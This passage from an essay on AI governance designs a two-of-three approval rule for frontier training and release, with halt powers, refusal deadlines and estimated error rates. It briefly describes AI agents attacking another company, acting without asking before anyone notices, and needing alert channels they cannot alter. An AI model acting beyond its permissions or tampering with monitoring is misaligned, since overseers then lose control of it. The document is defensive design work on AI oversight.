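Nuclear and AI decisions differ just as much in timing. A president may have only a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate, but training is gradual, and hardly any decision to train or release a model is that urgent. Most of the exceptions are decisions to stop something, such as cutting off an agent that is attacking another company, and a rule can let one person make those.

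Another difference is that people lose the benefits of a useful AI model every day that approvers hold it back, whereas on an ordinary day it harms nobody that the United States has not launched a nuclear weapon. Anyone designing an approval rule for AI therefore has to give wrongful refusals more weight than they would in a rule against an unprovoked nuclear strike.

### A worked design

These differences suggest a rule under which any two of three approvers can start an action, any one can stop it, and a refusal expires unless the approver justifies it. The approvers would be a committee of the developer's board, a government regulator, and an independent assessor whom the developer could not choose or dismiss. The chief executive would make requests but have no vote. Because only one approver belongs to the company, every approval would need at least one outsider.

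The rule would cover frontier training, internal deployment with access to important systems, and external release. The approvers would authorize training in stages. If they took two weeks on average to reply, a developer who asked for the next stage four weeks in advance would have a 95% chance of hearing from at least two of them in time, so training could usually continue without a break.

Any of the three approvers could halt work for 72 hours. Work would then resume unless two of them extended the halt. Nobody could order a second halt on the same evidence. If each approver had a 10% chance of needlessly halting a 90-day run once, and the halts did not overlap, the expected loss would be 0.9 days, or 1% of the run.

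An approver who refused would have 14 days to name a specific danger and the test or safeguard that would resolve it. If she did not, her refusal would expire without counting as consent, and a deputy from outside her chain of command would decide within a week. A justified refusal would last for 90 days, or until the developer produced the evidence she asked for. These rules would limit delays caused by neglect, but a determined approver could keep inventing reasons, so an auditor should review the reasons each year.

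With the error rates used throughout, this rule would pass 2.8% of harmful requests and 97.2% of good ones if all three approvers judged independently. But a bad chief executive who controlled the board committee would need approval from only one of the two outsiders, so 19% of his harmful requests would pass. A company that was sincerely wrong would have the same advantage. For actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights, both outsiders should therefore have to consent. That would lower the share of harmful requests that pass from 19% to 1%, but it would also block 19% of good requests.

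| Wrong actor | Harmful requests that pass | How the actor could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue employee | 2.8% | By using a machine that does not enforce the rule |
| Chief executive who controls the board committee | 19%, or 1% if both outsiders must consent | By ordering staff to remove the technical controls |
| Company that is wrong as a whole | 19%, or 1% if both outsiders must consent | By giving both outsiders the same mistaken evidence |
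| AI agent that never asks | No request to judge | By acting before anyone notices |

The percentages hold only if the outsiders gather some of their own evidence, and only for developers who are subject to the rule. If a country made access to advanced chips conditional on joining, as Belfield suggests, most developers in its territory would have to comply. The country would still need an agreement with other governments to reach developers abroad.

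For the AI agent, the useful parts of the design are the requirement to approve test conditions and the power to stop a test. OpenAI's staff had warnings for weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Monitoring systems should therefore send serious alerts to all three approvers at the same time, through a channel the models cannot alter. Each approver should be able to cut the agents' network access without asking the team running the test.
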